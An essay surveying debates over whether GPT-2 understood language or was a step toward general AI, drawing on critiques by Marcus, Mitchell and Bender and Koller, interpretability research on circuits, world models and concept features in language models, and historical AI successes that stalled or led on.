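In a 2019 essay, the blogger nost complained that critics such as Marcus overlooked what GPT-2 had achieved with language itself. Its verbs agreed with their subjects, its irregular forms were mostly right, and its long sentences were coherent. When Marcus published *The Algebraic Mind* in 2001, researchers were still struggling to build networks that could form the English past tense, and he reviewed 21 attempts. He argued there that a network may be following rules even if nothing in its design looks like a rule, and that researchers should ask which designs make this possible. By 2019 he was objecting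 that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks such as GPT-2, has no direct way to handle compositionality, the way a whole is built from its parts and their arrangement.

nost replied that there were two possibilities. GPT-2 might handle compositionality indirectly, which by the standard of Marcus's own book would be good enough. Or it might not handle it at all, in which case a program can write well without something that linguists had considered essential. Either would be an important discovery about language, even if GPT-2 had no common sense, as nost was happy to admit. nost also admitted that GPT-2 gave mixed results when asked to apply grammatical rules to invented words, which young children can do.

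Marcus's article established only that nobody had built grammatical structure into GPT-2. Training might have produced it, and finding out requires looking inside the model. nost also doubted that GPT-2 was a blank slate, because the transformer seemed to be the kind of helpful built-in design that Marcus had once called for. A year later nost had mostly given up this point, because new results from OpenAI suggested that older designs might have done as well with more data and computing power, and that transformers also worked for images and mathematics. If that is right, little of GPT-2's success came from a design suited to language, which supports Locke's blank-slate view more than Marcus's case for built-in structure.

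### A test without the giveaways

Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, prompted a half-sized version of GPT-2 with the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several runs, it produced an articulate and alarming passage in support. The passage cited two real papers that had nothing to do with vaccines or autism, but ended up stating that vaccines may not cause autism.

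Mitchell thought GPT-2 lacked the mental models people use to understand even simple sentences. Someone who reads that Susan went to the doctor and got a flu shot also knows that the needle hurt, that Susan probably didn't inject herself, and that she doesn't live at the doctor's office. OpenAI had listed "world modeling failures" among GPT-2's weaknesses, and in one of Mitchell's runs the model produced the claim that boiling water turns into iced water. She argued that OpenAI had understated the problem, because GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever".

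Her best evidence came from Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "Lions ate the zebras because they are predators", "they" refers to the lions, but replacing "predators" with "meaty" makes it refer to the zebras. People get nearly all of these right, while until shortly before GPT-2, programs did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. To test GPT-2, OpenAI replaced the pronoun with each of the two candidates and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. GPT-2 got about 70 percent of nearly 300 questions right.

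Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI then pointed out that many of these sentences contain giveaways. "Lions" appears near "predators" more often than "zebras" does, so a program can pick the lions without understanding who ate whom. The researchers wrote new schemas without such giveaways, and GPT-2 scored 51 percent on them.

This is much better evidence than the trophy and cookie examples. There are many questions, the score expected from guessing is known, and the comparison removes one shortcut. It strongly suggests that GPT-2 had relied on word association for most of its success with the original schemas. It does not quite show that GPT-2 had no world models, since a program could represent some simple facts and fail to use them on a hard question. Mitchell herself wrote that it was difficult to tell what GPT-2 had learned.

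She also considered whether more layers and better data might be enough to produce something like the talking computer in *Star Trek*, with or without real understanding, and said she would bet against it. Descendants of GPT-2 can now converse about almost anything. But their makers have also trained them in other ways, so their ability doesn't show that more layers and data were enough.

### Words without things

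Most of these criticisms rest on mistakes, which a better model might not make. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, offered an argument that does not depend on how good the model is. They distinguish form, which is any observable piece of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, which connects form to something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things people intend to communicate, the meaning relation M is a set of pairs:

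M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined understanding an expression as recovering the intent it is used to convey. A language model's training text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that the model cannot learn how expressions relate to intents, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with a brilliant octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English, but after listening to two stranded people for long enough, it can predict how one will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes one person's place in the conversation. It handles small talk well. When the other person describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it can still pass by replying "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help her.

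Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to a half-sized version of GPT-2. One of its suggestions was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that such problems were beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any program trained only to predict text.

That last prediction failed almost at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in basically the same way as GPT-2, could often add three-digit numbers. One could reply that the web contains more than form, because a correct sum links a question to its answer. Bender and Koller allow something like this for computer code. They accept that a learner might get the meaning of code from tests that programmers publish, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, though they think its developer would first have to equip it to recognize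 those tests. OpenAI did not have to equip GPT-3 in this way for sums.

They also discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no matched sentences. They write that if these systems became as good as ordinary ones, this would either seem to contradict their conclusion or show that accurate translation does not require understanding. The second option makes the argument hard to refute, because someone who takes it can say of any new ability that it never required understanding.

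Part of the argument still holds. GPT-2 learned only from text, so it could not have picked out a coconut in a photograph, and a bigger model with more text would have had the same problem. But many of the leading models now learn from images too, and Bender and Koller agree that such data can teach at least some meaning. They also say that language models may be important components of a full solution, which leaves room for the ancestry claim. They reject a strong version of the distance claim, that the models are already close to a full solution.

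### The same questions, asked again

In 2022 Alexander tested an advanced version of GPT-3 on nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and he describes the results in *My Bet*. Marcus's prompts had been public for two years, so Alexander also tried a similar new example of each to make sure that OpenAI hadn't simply added the right answers.

| Prompt | GPT-2 | Advanced GPT-3 | Alexander's verdict on GPT-3 |
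|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies and another make | five | three | right |
| Four plates with one cookie each hold | 24 | 4 | right |
| I left my keys in a pub and went home. They are now | on an old genie in a tower | in my purse | wrong |
| A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | some drops of beer | a third of a litre of water | wrong |
| If you drink bottles of hydrochloric acid, you will | get sick of it | die | right |
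| If you drop an anvil on your foot, it will | cramp up | bleed | unclear |
| I grew up in Mykonos and speak fluent | Creole | Greek | right |
| I grew up in Trenton and speak fluent | Spanish | Spanish | unclear |
| I grew up in Hamburg and speak fluent | English | German | right |

Alexander counted five to seven correct answers and thought the prompts were to blame for some of the others. For example, an American who says in English that they are fluent in a language probably doesn't mean English. When he changed the prompt to ask for the first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English. He needed two more attempts to get the right answer about the keys, and the second was a direct question. Rewording a question until the answer is right is a lenient way to grade, but it shows that GPT-3 had the information. The first prompts tested whether it could infer that it was being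 tested.

He also tried six prompts from an August 2020 article in which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticized the original GPT-3. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The original model's answer was to saw the door in half, while the newer model's was to take the legs off the table. Alexander gave the newer model 4.5 out of 6.

Those six came from a larger collection. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests of the original model. The even split doesn't measure how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions, as Davis and Marcus admitted at the time, because they had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it handled well without keeping count. Some of the grading was also harsh. In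 one story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had the diner borrow a neighbor's spoon. Davis and Marcus marked this as a failure because people don't do that in restaurants, but nost pointed out that people don't drink soup with their eyeglasses either.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus denied that GPT-3 had a world model, though he accepted that it was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given question right. He also complained that OpenAI had never given him and Davis proper access to GPT-3. He offered to bet that the two of them could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

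Both men expected failures, so finding some would not have shown which of them was right. People fail such questions too, as the five-year-old in Alexander's comparison did. She scored 73 percent and GPT-3 scored 63 percent. His two sets had 15 prompts in total. If he used those, the scores were 11 and 9.5 out of 15, and a difference of one and a half questions is far too small to rank a child and a program.

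Today's leading models easily answer the questions about trophies, cookies and keys, including newly written versions. Marcus was right that GPT-2's knowledge was "superficial and unreliable" and that its fluency hid this. But he was wrong to judge the method by a single model when he wrote that GPT-2 was a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Judging that requires comparing at least two models of different sizes, and the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested that the existing approach was still worth investing in.

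Fixing the mistakes doesn't prove that the newer models understand, either. Alexander offered an example against his own side. ELIZA would answer "Hello" with "Hello" even in the middle of an hour-long conversation. An ELIZA 2.0 could ask why the user was saying hello again and still be nothing like a human mind.

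## Do these models connect concepts, or only words?

An answer, right or wrong, doesn't show how a program arrived at it. When GPT-2 wrote that someone from Athens speaks Greek, it may have used something like the idea of a Greek city, or it may only have learned that "Athens" and "Greek" tend to appear together. Test questions can hardly separate these possibilities, but experiments inside the model can, because researchers can read every number in GPT-2 while it runs, change any of them, and see what it writes instead. Since 2022, such experiments have found connections between concepts along with many shortcuts, so Marcus's claim that these models have no world models at all is too strong.

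### Concepts as directions

The full-sized GPT-2 represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers. These numbers mark a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. A concept can correspond to a direction in that space, and the further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stood for how far north a place is. To measure a list such as (2, 1) along this direction, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

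northness = (0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) = 2

To find a direction like this, researchers run the model on the names of many places and look for the direction whose measurements best fit the true latitudes. They call this probing. The usual score for the fit, R², is 1 if the fit is perfect and 0 if it is no better than guessing the average latitude every time. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) mentions a world map that earlier researchers found in a language model this way.

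A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so changing the numbers is a stronger test than reading them. Subtracting the direction four times from (2, 1) gives (−0.4, −2.2). This changes the measurement from 2 to −2, so the place is now as far south as it was north. If the model then writes about penguins instead of polar bears, the direction affects its output. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information the probe found, or it may hold the same information somewhere else as well.

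We can test whether a model connects two concepts by changing its representation of one and checking whether what it does with the other changes as their meanings would lead us to expect. The connection should also hold across many wordings, because if it holds only for particular words, the model has connected only those words.

### How GPT-2 picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to fully explain one of GPT-2's behaviors, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It studied the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*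 (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 percent, probably because it counts an answer as wrong if a word other than the two names is the most probable.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with the output it produced when the sentence contained three unrelated names instead. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, that head contributed to the preference, and they next looked for the heads that fed into it. They concluded that a circuit of 26 heads discards any name that appears twice and outputs the remaining name.

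This method tracks repeated words and their positions, not people or gifts. The heads that detect repeated names also detect repeats in strings of random tokens, and the heads that rule out "John" rely more on where the name first appeared than on the name itself. The researchers chose the names at random, so GPT-2 could not have memorized the answers and had learned something more abstract than which words go together. It had learned something closer to "this word has come up before" than to "John is the one giving".

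Wang and colleagues used this to make the model fail. They added a sentence about Mary having a good day to the middle of the passage, so that both names appeared twice. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but GPT-2 then preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent.

It still preferred "Mary" in the other 77 percent, though, which the method can't explain because it would discard both names. The account was incomplete in other ways too. When the researchers disabled the three heads that copy the name to the end, the preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads copied it instead. The circuit retained 87 percent of the preference when everything outside it was switched off, but removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

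Later work both weakened and strengthened the evidence for this circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that scores like the 87 percent depend heavily on small choices about how to switch off the rest of the network. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that when the second name is also repeated, GPT-2 reuses the same heads with a few extra links between them. The circuit is therefore more flexible than its original description, which shouldn't be taken as a full account of how GPT-2 handles even this one type of sentence.

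### How GPT-2 compares years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested whether the smallest GPT-2 predicts that a war ends after it begins. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", added up the probabilities it assigned to two-digit endings above 32, and subtracted the probabilities of the rest. The result averaged 82 points out of a possible 100, so the model strongly favored years after the war began.

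In the circuit they found, attention heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence. Feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that work on each position separately, then raise the probability of later years. To check this, the researchers gave the rest of the network a sentence in which the war began in 1701, so that only the circuit received the real date. The score stayed at 73. When they gave the circuit the 1701 sentence and the rest of the network the real date, the score fell to −37, meaning the model gave impossible years more probability than possible ones.

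The same study shows why probing is not enough. Hanna and colleagues plotted the model's internal lists for different starting years and found the years arranged in order, which looks very much like a concept of number. But removing the dimensions that held this order barely changed the model's performance. A more thorough method, which removed the information about the year that a simple probe could read from the attention heads, lowered the score only from 82 to 65.

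They then tried other sentences. The circuit also worked for prices, as in a watch that costs from $1732 to $17-something, so it was not tied to wars or to the word "lasted". But GPT-2 also used the circuit to fill in the start year of a war that *ended* in 1732, and wrongly predicted a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it used different components and repeated "32".

Hanna and colleagues place GPT-2's "greater than" circuit somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability. The circuit might even be a lookup table of which years follow which, with a fairly sophisticated mechanism that controls when it is used. I would expect anyone with the concept of "greater than" to also have "smaller than", but GPT-2 did not.

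### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

The concept of a person or a place should bring many facts with it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such facts in the full-sized GPT-2 by running it three times on the same text:

1. They gave it "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its internal numbers while it predicted "Seattle".
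2. They added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They kept the noise but restored one internal list to its value from the first run, to see whether "Seattle" recovered.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single list of numbers in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

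Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts by changing one of those layers. They treated it as a table of numbers, W, that turns a key k, standing for the subject, into a value v, standing for what the model knows about it. They looked for a new table W′ that gives the chosen subject a new value,

W′k = v(new),

while changing the values of all other keys as little as possible.

In one test, researchers edited GPT-2 to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The researchers had not entered the words "physician" or "vaccine", so the edit must have changed something more general than one sentence about Curie. It did not change the field GPT-2 gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan. Across 7,500 such false facts, the edited model preferred the new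 answer to the old one in 96 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it preferred the true answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before the edit.

But the edits work in only one direction. GPT-2 stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. People also recall some things better in one direction, such as the meaning of a foreign word, but they can usually see that two such sentences state the same fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that edits by several methods often fail to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. The editing methods may be partly responsible, since a fact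 learned in training could have better links to other facts than one added later by editing.

Later work also weakened the claim about where GPT-2 stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited place was necessary, or the best one to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that edits don't always work best in the places that tracing identifies. The Curie experiment still shows that GPT-2 had a representation of Curie that affected many different sentences, but it is weaker evidence that the facts about him are stored in one particular layer.

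### A board that the model never saw

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own color, so one move can change several squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network with GPT's design that was trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. There are far too many possible games for the network to memorize.

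The network learned to predict legal moves, and probes could read the state of the board from its internal numbers. When the researchers changed those numbers to represent a disc as a different color, the predicted moves changed to match. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the same network represents the board in simple directions like those described above.

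*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. By that definition, training on next-token prediction can produce a world model. But Othello is a very small world whose rules fully determine which moves are legal, while GPT-2 learned from text that describes a much larger world, often badly.

Even in Othello, the network may keep only part of the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello networks and then gave them small new tasks in which every board had a random label. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that reach the same position, and should usually tell different positions apart. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their transformer scored 0.70 on giving the same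 answer and 0.62 on telling positions apart. A transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the boards often had mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The networks seem to have kept what they needed to predict the next move and represented the rest less accurately. But the training helped a great deal on more natural questions, raising the transformer's accuracy at telling which color had more discs from 75 to 96 percent. So the network had learned a lot about the board, even if it did not organize everything around the board.

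### Orbits without gravity

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems it had not seen.

They then trained it a little further to output the force of gravity on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them:

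F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The predicted forces were poor. To find out what law they implied, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For one group of solar systems, it returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. For four other groups, it returned four other formulas, all nonsense. When the program was given predictions from a simple method that started from the true masses and positions, it found Newton's law every time, so the test could be passed.

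They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so it shows at most that these models failed to recognize when to apply a law they could easily have recited.

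Liu and colleagues traced the smaller model's failure largely to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network had no indication that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. It learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and without accurate positions it could not compute distances, let alone forces.

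Liu and colleagues gave their networks the actual coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. What they learned then depended on how much of the past they could see:

| Past positions visible | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

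When the network could see many past positions, it fitted an ellipse to the path and continued the curve, roughly as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When it could see only two, it computed something very close to Newton's force. This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the networks used these quantities, but it suggests that the same design can arrive at either description.

The network that fitted ellipses was also better at predicting. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument that predicting text well requires learning about whatever produced it, because training rewards the description that predicts best, which may not be the one that explains the most. But fitting ellipses doesn't show that the network lacks concepts. Kepler described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them, and he had the concept of a planet.

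### From Dallas to Austin

By 2025, researchers could trace some of the steps inside a commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable replacement for parts of the network. It had 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognizable concept. The researchers traced how the features affected one another, then tested the results by making changes in the original model.

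One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku answered "Austin". Tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the answer didn't depend only on Dallas and Austin often appearing together. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

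This is close to an ideal test of whether a model connects concepts. The word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and changing the representation of Texas changed the answer as its meaning would suggest. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

They also found evidence that Haiku can plan for a word several tokens ahead, even though it produces one token at a time. Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting features for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time.

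These examples are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they found planned words in about half of the poems. The stand-in network also does not perfectly match the original. The experiments show that Haiku sometimes reasons in steps or plans a rhyme, but not how often.

### Did the connections become more sophisticated?

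The most direct evidence comes from translation. Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active when a model read the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If 60 features were active in English and 60 in French, with 40 in common, the overlap would be 40/80, or one half. In the middle layers, many features responded to the meaning regardless of language. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

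Those shared features also affect what Haiku writes. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in all three languages, but replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a suitable synonym in each language.

Haiku's connections also work in a wider range of situations than the ones researchers found in GPT-2. One of its features responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The feature is active in plain sums such as 36 + 59, and also when Haiku predicts the year of volume 36 of a scientific journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the correct year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. GPT-2's circuit for comparing years, by contrast, didn't distinguish a war's beginning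 from its end.

So the connections probably did become more sophisticated, in that they run through more steps, depend less on particular words, and apply correctly in more contexts. The comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect because researchers used different tools on different tasks, and the older tools may have missed some of GPT-2's abilities. The overlap between languages is firmer evidence because researchers measured it the same way in two models, though neither was GPT-2.

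*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) disputes the common belief that models' representations improve as the models grow. It hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to split one ability into redundant pieces and tangle them up with unrelated abilities, so that changing one behavior disturbs another. GPT-2's handling of years loosely fits the first part of this hypothesis, about splitting. The model used its "greater than" circuit for some comparisons, and entirely different components for others that the same circuit could have solved. Haiku also splits addition into pieces, but these work together, and the model can reuse them elsewhere. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, another uses a memorized table to work out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95.

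When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the sum, it described carrying the one, but they had seen it use a different method internally. People can also be wrong about how they reached an answer, so this doesn't show that Haiku's thinking differs in kind from ours. Nor is it enough, to show the two are the same kind, that Haiku connects concepts. Testing that would require comparing the steps inside the model with those inside a person, and nobody can yet replace Texas with California in a person's thinking to see whether they answer "Sacramento".

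## When does an early success show that the goal is getting closer?

Even if GPT-2 connected some concepts, it could have been a dead end. Many AI programs have done something no machine had done before, and people have often called them first steps. Mitchell (2021) collects examples in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Admirers called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and people called GPT-3 a first step too. Hardly anyone would now trace the leading AI models back to Deep Blue or Watson.

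### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, coined the term "first-step fallacy". He noticed that people who got a computer to do something for the first time tended to treat the rest of the work as a technical exercise. He thought this was a mistake, because going from nothing to a poor performance is much easier than going from a poor performance to a good one.

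Bar-Hillel's complaint allows that the researchers had the right approach and underestimated how much work remained, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that the approach would lead to AI at all. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he describes the fallacy as the belief that AI has been inching along a continuum since the first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

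Mitchell applies the idea to narrow and general intelligence. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, she criticizes the view that progress in one domain is ultimately progress toward AI that works in all of them.

The faulty inference goes like this:

1. A program can now do a little of something that no program could do before.
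2. What remains is more of the same.
3. So the program has brought us closer to the goal.

The first statement does not support the second. The second may still be true, but we would need a separate reason to think that more steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal.

### What the monkey leaves out

We know that a monkey can't reach the moon by climbing a tree because the tallest trees are about 115 meters high and the moon is about 384,000 kilometers away. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI. Anyone who compares GPT-2 to the monkey is therefore assuming that an obstacle exists when they ought to prove it.

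Skeptics have sometimes named the wrong obstacle. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert's summary is hostile, but if it is accurate, Dreyfus was wrong, since robots now play table tennis.

Bar-Hillel made a more serious mistake. His *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (1962) argued that computers would not translate well by following fixed rules, and that learning would not help them much either. He thought a good translator needs intelligence, general knowledge and expertise in the subject, as well as knowledge of both languages. Children can master grammar from a few hundred thousand utterances, he wrote, only because evolution has given their brains a special structure for language. He pronounced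 translation by learning machines "still-born" and advised engineers to forget about teaching computers to construct grammars until they could give a computer a similar starting point.

For a long time, this looked like good judgment. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, endorsed Bar-Hillel's predictions more than thirty years later. But neural networks now translate well, and GPT-2 learned grammar without a built-in structure for it, though from far more words than a child hears. Bar-Hillel had limited his claim to learning methods known or foreseeable in 1962, but the machines he dismissed included perceptrons, simple predecessors of the neural networks GPT-2 uses.

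So a skeptic who correctly says that a first success proves little can still be wrong about the obstacles to the goal. Looking at past successes whose outcomes we know helps us tell which ones mattered.

### Three successes that stalled

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, or perhaps three.

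Hutchins (2004) describes the program in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. The program had a dictionary of 250 stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and some code numbers, and six rules for using the codes. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" can belong to the word for coal or the word for angle. When the computer read the stem's code, it checked the code of the ending that followed, and printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" or "coal" if the ending was "-ya". Another rule reversed two words, so the Russian "general major" became "major general".

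The team had chosen the sentences in advance. None was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Most were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, so the program could have handled more sentences like them with a bigger dictionary. The sentences on other subjects impressed reporters most, but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for them. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, the researchers examined the coding for a few months and abandoned it.

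A decade later, several groups could translate general scientific text, but badly. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the 1966 report by the American advisory committee ALPAC, prints samples from an article on space biology. In one, from what was essentially the later Georgetown system, guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". In another, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". Readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers worked 21 percent more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee noted that the 1954 samples were more readable than the later ones and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins points out that the comparison is unfair to the later systems, because nobody had chosen the text to suit them. The comparison still illustrates well how little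 the 1954 output had shown.

The second case is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It obeyed typed commands about toy blocks on a table, moving them with a simulated arm. *Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) explains why he chose blocks. People use all sorts of knowledge to understand a sentence, and he thought it would be folly to try to give a program all of it, so he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program deep knowledge of that.

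Researchers hoped to make such miniature worlds more realistic and then combine them. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by the Dreyfus brothers, argues that this failed because everyday understanding is not a collection of separate little worlds. People can understand the worlds of business or the theater only if they already have the common sense that the blocks programs left out. Winograd lost faith in the approach and began teaching the philosopher Heidegger in his computer science course. A commenter on the post *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* defends the optimists, arguing that SHRDLU really did understand its blocks and that rapid progress in the preceding decade made high hopes reasonable. The point about rapid progress is fair, but Winograd had said openly that he was leaving out most of what people know, so people could have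 asked at the time how it would be put back.

The third case is chess, where Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves and scoring the positions with criteria its designers had built for the game. In 1962, Bar-Hillel described the same reliance on the designer as a limitation of a celebrated checkers program. The program improved with practice, but its inventor had supplied the rules and the strategies, and training only changed how it ranked the strategies. It never had to make the kind of discoveries that learning a language requires.

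### Two that led on

In 1954, the writer Neil Macdonald compared the Georgetown demonstration to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk. He meant to emphasize how much work remained, but the Wrights' flight also had two strengths that the demonstration lacked. It could be extended without a new idea for every extra hundred meters, and it took place in air the Wrights didn't control. Their first flight, on December 17, 1903, lasted 12 seconds, and their fourth, on the same day and in the same machine, lasted 59 seconds. Less than two years later, Wilbur flew an improved version for 39 minutes.

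Perceptrons took much longer to succeed. In the 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt trained these networks to sort simple patterns by adjusting the strengths of their connections. The publicity was as exaggerated as any in 1954. The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

In a 1969 critique, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer would need an impractically large number of parts to do certain simple things, such as tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. Their proofs did not cover networks with more layers, for which they offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension would be sterile. By 1970, only a few underfunded researchers still worked on neural networks.

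Networks with several layers revived the perceptron approach in the 1980s. Around 2010, as Mitchell recounts, huge collections of data from the web, faster chips and better training methods made such networks the leading approach to speech recognition, image recognition and translation. GPT-2 is a network of this general type. Whether or not GPT-2 was a step toward AGI, the perceptron, unlike the 1954 translation program, turned out to be a step toward machines that translate.

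### Could anyone have told them apart?

Impressive early results were a poor guide to progress. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recall that in the 1960s, programs with hand-written rules were easily proving theorems in logic, while perceptrons needed a great deal of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Most researchers concluded that the people writing rules were ahead.

The work needed to extend each result was a better guide. At Georgetown, a person had to give every new word its codes, and a new type of sentence could require a new rule. Dostert estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, but the demonstration did not test this. A reporter could have begun to test it by asking for a translation of a sentence with "not" in it. Extending SHRDLU would have required its builders to supply common sense by hand, and nobody knew how to do that. Rosenblatt did not have to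 write a rule for each pattern, because his machine adjusted itself to examples.

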